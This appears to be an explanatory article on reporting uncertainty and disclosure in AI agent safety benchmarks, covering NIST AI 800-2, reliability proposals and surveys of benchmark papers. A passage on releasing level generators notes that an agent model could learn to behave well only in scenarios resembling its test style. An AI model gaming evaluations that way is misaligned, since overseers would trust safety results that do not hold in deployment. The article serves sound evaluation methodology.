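| Definition of harm, and the error rate of any judge model | "Unsafe behaviour" | Mislabelled episodes |
| Reference scores: task completion, and the unsafe rates of inactive and random agents | Missing | Agents that are safe because they do nothing |
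| Interval, and the method of calculating it | Missing | Uncertainty that leaves out differences between runs or between levels |
| Exclusions: crashed runs, discarded levels, other measures and analyses | Missing | Results chosen because they looked good |
| Results for every run on every level | Missing | Patterns that averages hide |

A name and version number may not be enough to identify the software. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) points out that developers can replace the files behind a version label without changing the label, and recommends giving a digest, a code computed from the files. Companies can also redirect a language model's name to a newer model, so the date of the test matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording system prompts, scoring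 instructions and the judge's version exactly, because small changes in wording may alter a safety verdict.

A level seed reproduces a level only with the same generator code, so it is safer to save the levels too. When a language model writes the scenarios, as in Bloom, the only way to reproduce them is to save the text.

### The claim rewritten

Suppose the study trained three agents with the new method and three without it. Each agent played the same 100 held-out levels once, and the two groups completed similar shares of their tasks (71% with the method and 74% without). Their unsafe rates were:

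| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 14% | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| With the method | 6% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

The average did halve. If the evaluator treated the 300 episodes in each group as independent, the 95% interval for the fall would be 4.3 to 15.7 percentage points, and the method would look clearly safer. But the claim is about a training method, so each training run is one observation. The standard deviations between agents are 6 and 4 points, and the t-multiplier for six runs in two groups is 2.776, which gives

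10 ± 2.776 × √(6²/3 + 4²/3) = 10 ± 11.6 points

The interval runs from a rise of 1.6 points to a fall of 21.6. In relative terms, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 78% to an increase of about 11%. A statement that these data could support is:

> On 100 held-out levels from version 1.2 of the generator, with sampled actions, three agents trained with our method did harm in 6%, 10% and 14% of episodes, compared with 14%, 20% and 26% for three agents trained without it. The average was 10 percentage points lower with the method (95% t-interval across training runs: 21.6 points lower to 1.6 points higher). Task completion was 71% with the method and 74% without. Three training runs per group are too few to establish that the method reduces harm on these levels.

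This is less impressive than "halves unsafe behaviour", but it is still useful, because another team could add its own runs to these six.

Giving the rates themselves also prevents a misunderstanding, because the original sentence would have been equally true if the rates had been 2% and 1%. The difference would then have been six harmful episodes against three. Even if all the episodes were independent, two equally safe methods with nine harmful episodes between them would split them at least that unevenly about half the time.

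The rewritten statement covers only these 100 levels. To extend it to the generator's other levels, a reader needs the result of every run on every level, which here is a file of 600 zeros and ones. The method's three agents did harm in a total of 30 episodes. If these episodes overlapped on the same levels as much as possible, they would fall on 14 levels, and the standard error of the agents' average over new levels would be 2.7 points. If they fell on 30 different levels, the standard error would be 1.5 points. The averages are the same in both cases, so a reader can only tell them apart from the full results.

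### NIST AI 800-2 and the Princeton response

On 30 January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released an initial draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers some of these items. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices for technical staff who test language models and agents. The practices include choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

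The NIST draft discussed in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks evaluators to define their objectives, document the settings, quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as averages, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft names randomness in a model's outputs and the choice of test items as sources of variation, which correspond to the episode and level components. It does not name the run component, which a claim about a training method also needs.

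NIST took comments on the initial draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version since. Its newest draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on 24 November, is a separate guideline. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still linked to the initial draft of AI 800-2. That document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It recommends repeated trials, power calculations where possible, and confidence intervals or standard errors. It does not cover agent tests or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, but it notes that many of the practices also apply to agents.

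The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right, alongside capability. They divide it into four parts:

- consistency, whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness, whether it copes with changes such as a reworded request or a software fault;
- predictability, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail;
- safety, how serious its failures are.

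Researchers who tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. Their main argument is that an average success rate hides whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or fails unpredictably on any of them. If it always fails on the same tasks, a developer can fix the failures or keep the agent away from those tasks.

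They also recommend running every task several times (they used five) and reporting the worst outcomes and how much the results vary on each task. NIST's draft mainly treats the number of trials as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Both approaches make sense, because repeats measure consistency, while new levels improve the precision of the average more. An evaluator who wants both can run most levels once and repeat a random subset.

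### How often safety tests report uncertainty

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the share of outcomes in one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless. An unsafe rate is one such measure. The measure itself is fine, but these benchmarks typically included no confidence interval for it. Almost all of the 210 (94%) included some acknowledgment of uncertainty, but this was usually a disclaimer that didn't estimate how far off the figure might be.

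Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat their hand-coded counts as signs of trends rather than precise measurements. Because 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed tested single exchanges with a model, their review describes chatbot tests better than agent tests.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

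Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked specifically at agents, but measured how fully papers described their tests rather than whether they reported uncertainty. They began after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what appeared to be the same model. The two reports used different scaffolds, and an afternoon of reading did not settle which score to cite.

One study scored 12 well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how well each documented the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older, static tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models or gave a digest for its test environment.

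Only the agent papers had to describe a scaffold and environment, but leaving that category out would lower their average slightly, to 0.36. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures therefore don't support their suggestion that this requirement partly explains the agent papers' lower scores. One auditor did all the scoring, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi think another might change two or three individual scores. Raising or lowering three of the agent papers' scores by half a point each would move their average by only about 0.04. The larger limitation is that the 12 chosen papers may not be typical of the field.

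### Publishing levels or keeping them secret

One objection to full disclosure is that developers can train on published test levels, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate later results on them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests keeping test questions or answers private.

An evaluator can publish a level generator and its settings but withhold the test seeds. Other researchers can then inspect the population of levels and draw their own samples, while developers can't train on the exact test set. The seeds have to be hard to guess, so numbering them from 0 to 99 would not work. The generator also has to produce far more levels than anyone could train on. Withholding seeds would achieve little in the 5 × 5 lava grid, where a developer could train on all 13,800 arrangements.

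When seeds are withheld, readers have to trust that the evaluator did not choose convenient ones. The evaluator can address this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the seed list before the test and the list itself afterwards. The hash is a short code that anyone can recompute from the list, and changing a single seed would change it. If the seeds are long random numbers, nobody can realistically recover the list from the hash. Once the list is public, the next test needs new seeds.

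An outside body can also hold the test material. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders can't search hidden data for faults such as SafeLife's empty boards. Publishing a random sample of levels that the test will not use would let them check for common faults.

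Keeping a separate final test set makes the final result less precise when the supply of questions is fixed. The network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of questions to refine the test and reserving 20–30% for the final result. With 200 questions, this would leave 40 to 60 for the final result, and the margin of error for a rate near 50% would be 12.7 to 15.5 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for all 200. An evaluator with a level generator can avoid this loss of precision by generating more levels.

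Releasing the generator is riskier for language-model agents. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar scenarios from it, and the model might learn to behave well only in situations with that style. Testing with new seeds would not reveal this, because the scenarios would still have the same style. Evaluators could release the generator but withhold a second set of scenarios from a different source. If the model does much worse on the second set, good results on the first may not extend to deployment.

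### Checklists and sound design

Another objection is that researchers can complete a long checklist without designing a good study. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a paper could get full marks on their scale despite using the wrong benchmark, a poor comparison or contaminated data. It could also get full marks without a confidence interval, because none of their five categories requires one.

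Requiring error bars does not solve the problem either. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a checklist on which authors can answer "yes" if their main results have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. Authors who replay one deterministic agent ten times could answer "yes" even though their error bars have zero width. The checklist's more detailed instructions are more useful, because they say that authors should state which source of variation the bars describe, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Readers could then see that the bars describe only variation across ten replays by one agent.

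Some items don't apply to every study. A test of one finished language model has no training seeds to report, and a fixed list of known hazards has no generator. Evaluators should be able to mark such items as not applicable and explain why.

Reporting can take little extra work if the test software does it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines of code to each of two open-source agent programs to save the settings, costs and failure counts to a file after every run. The international network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize. Publishing the results of every run on every level is a good candidate because it requires no further testing and lets readers recalculate the interval, compare methods level by level and check whether a few levels account for most of the harm.
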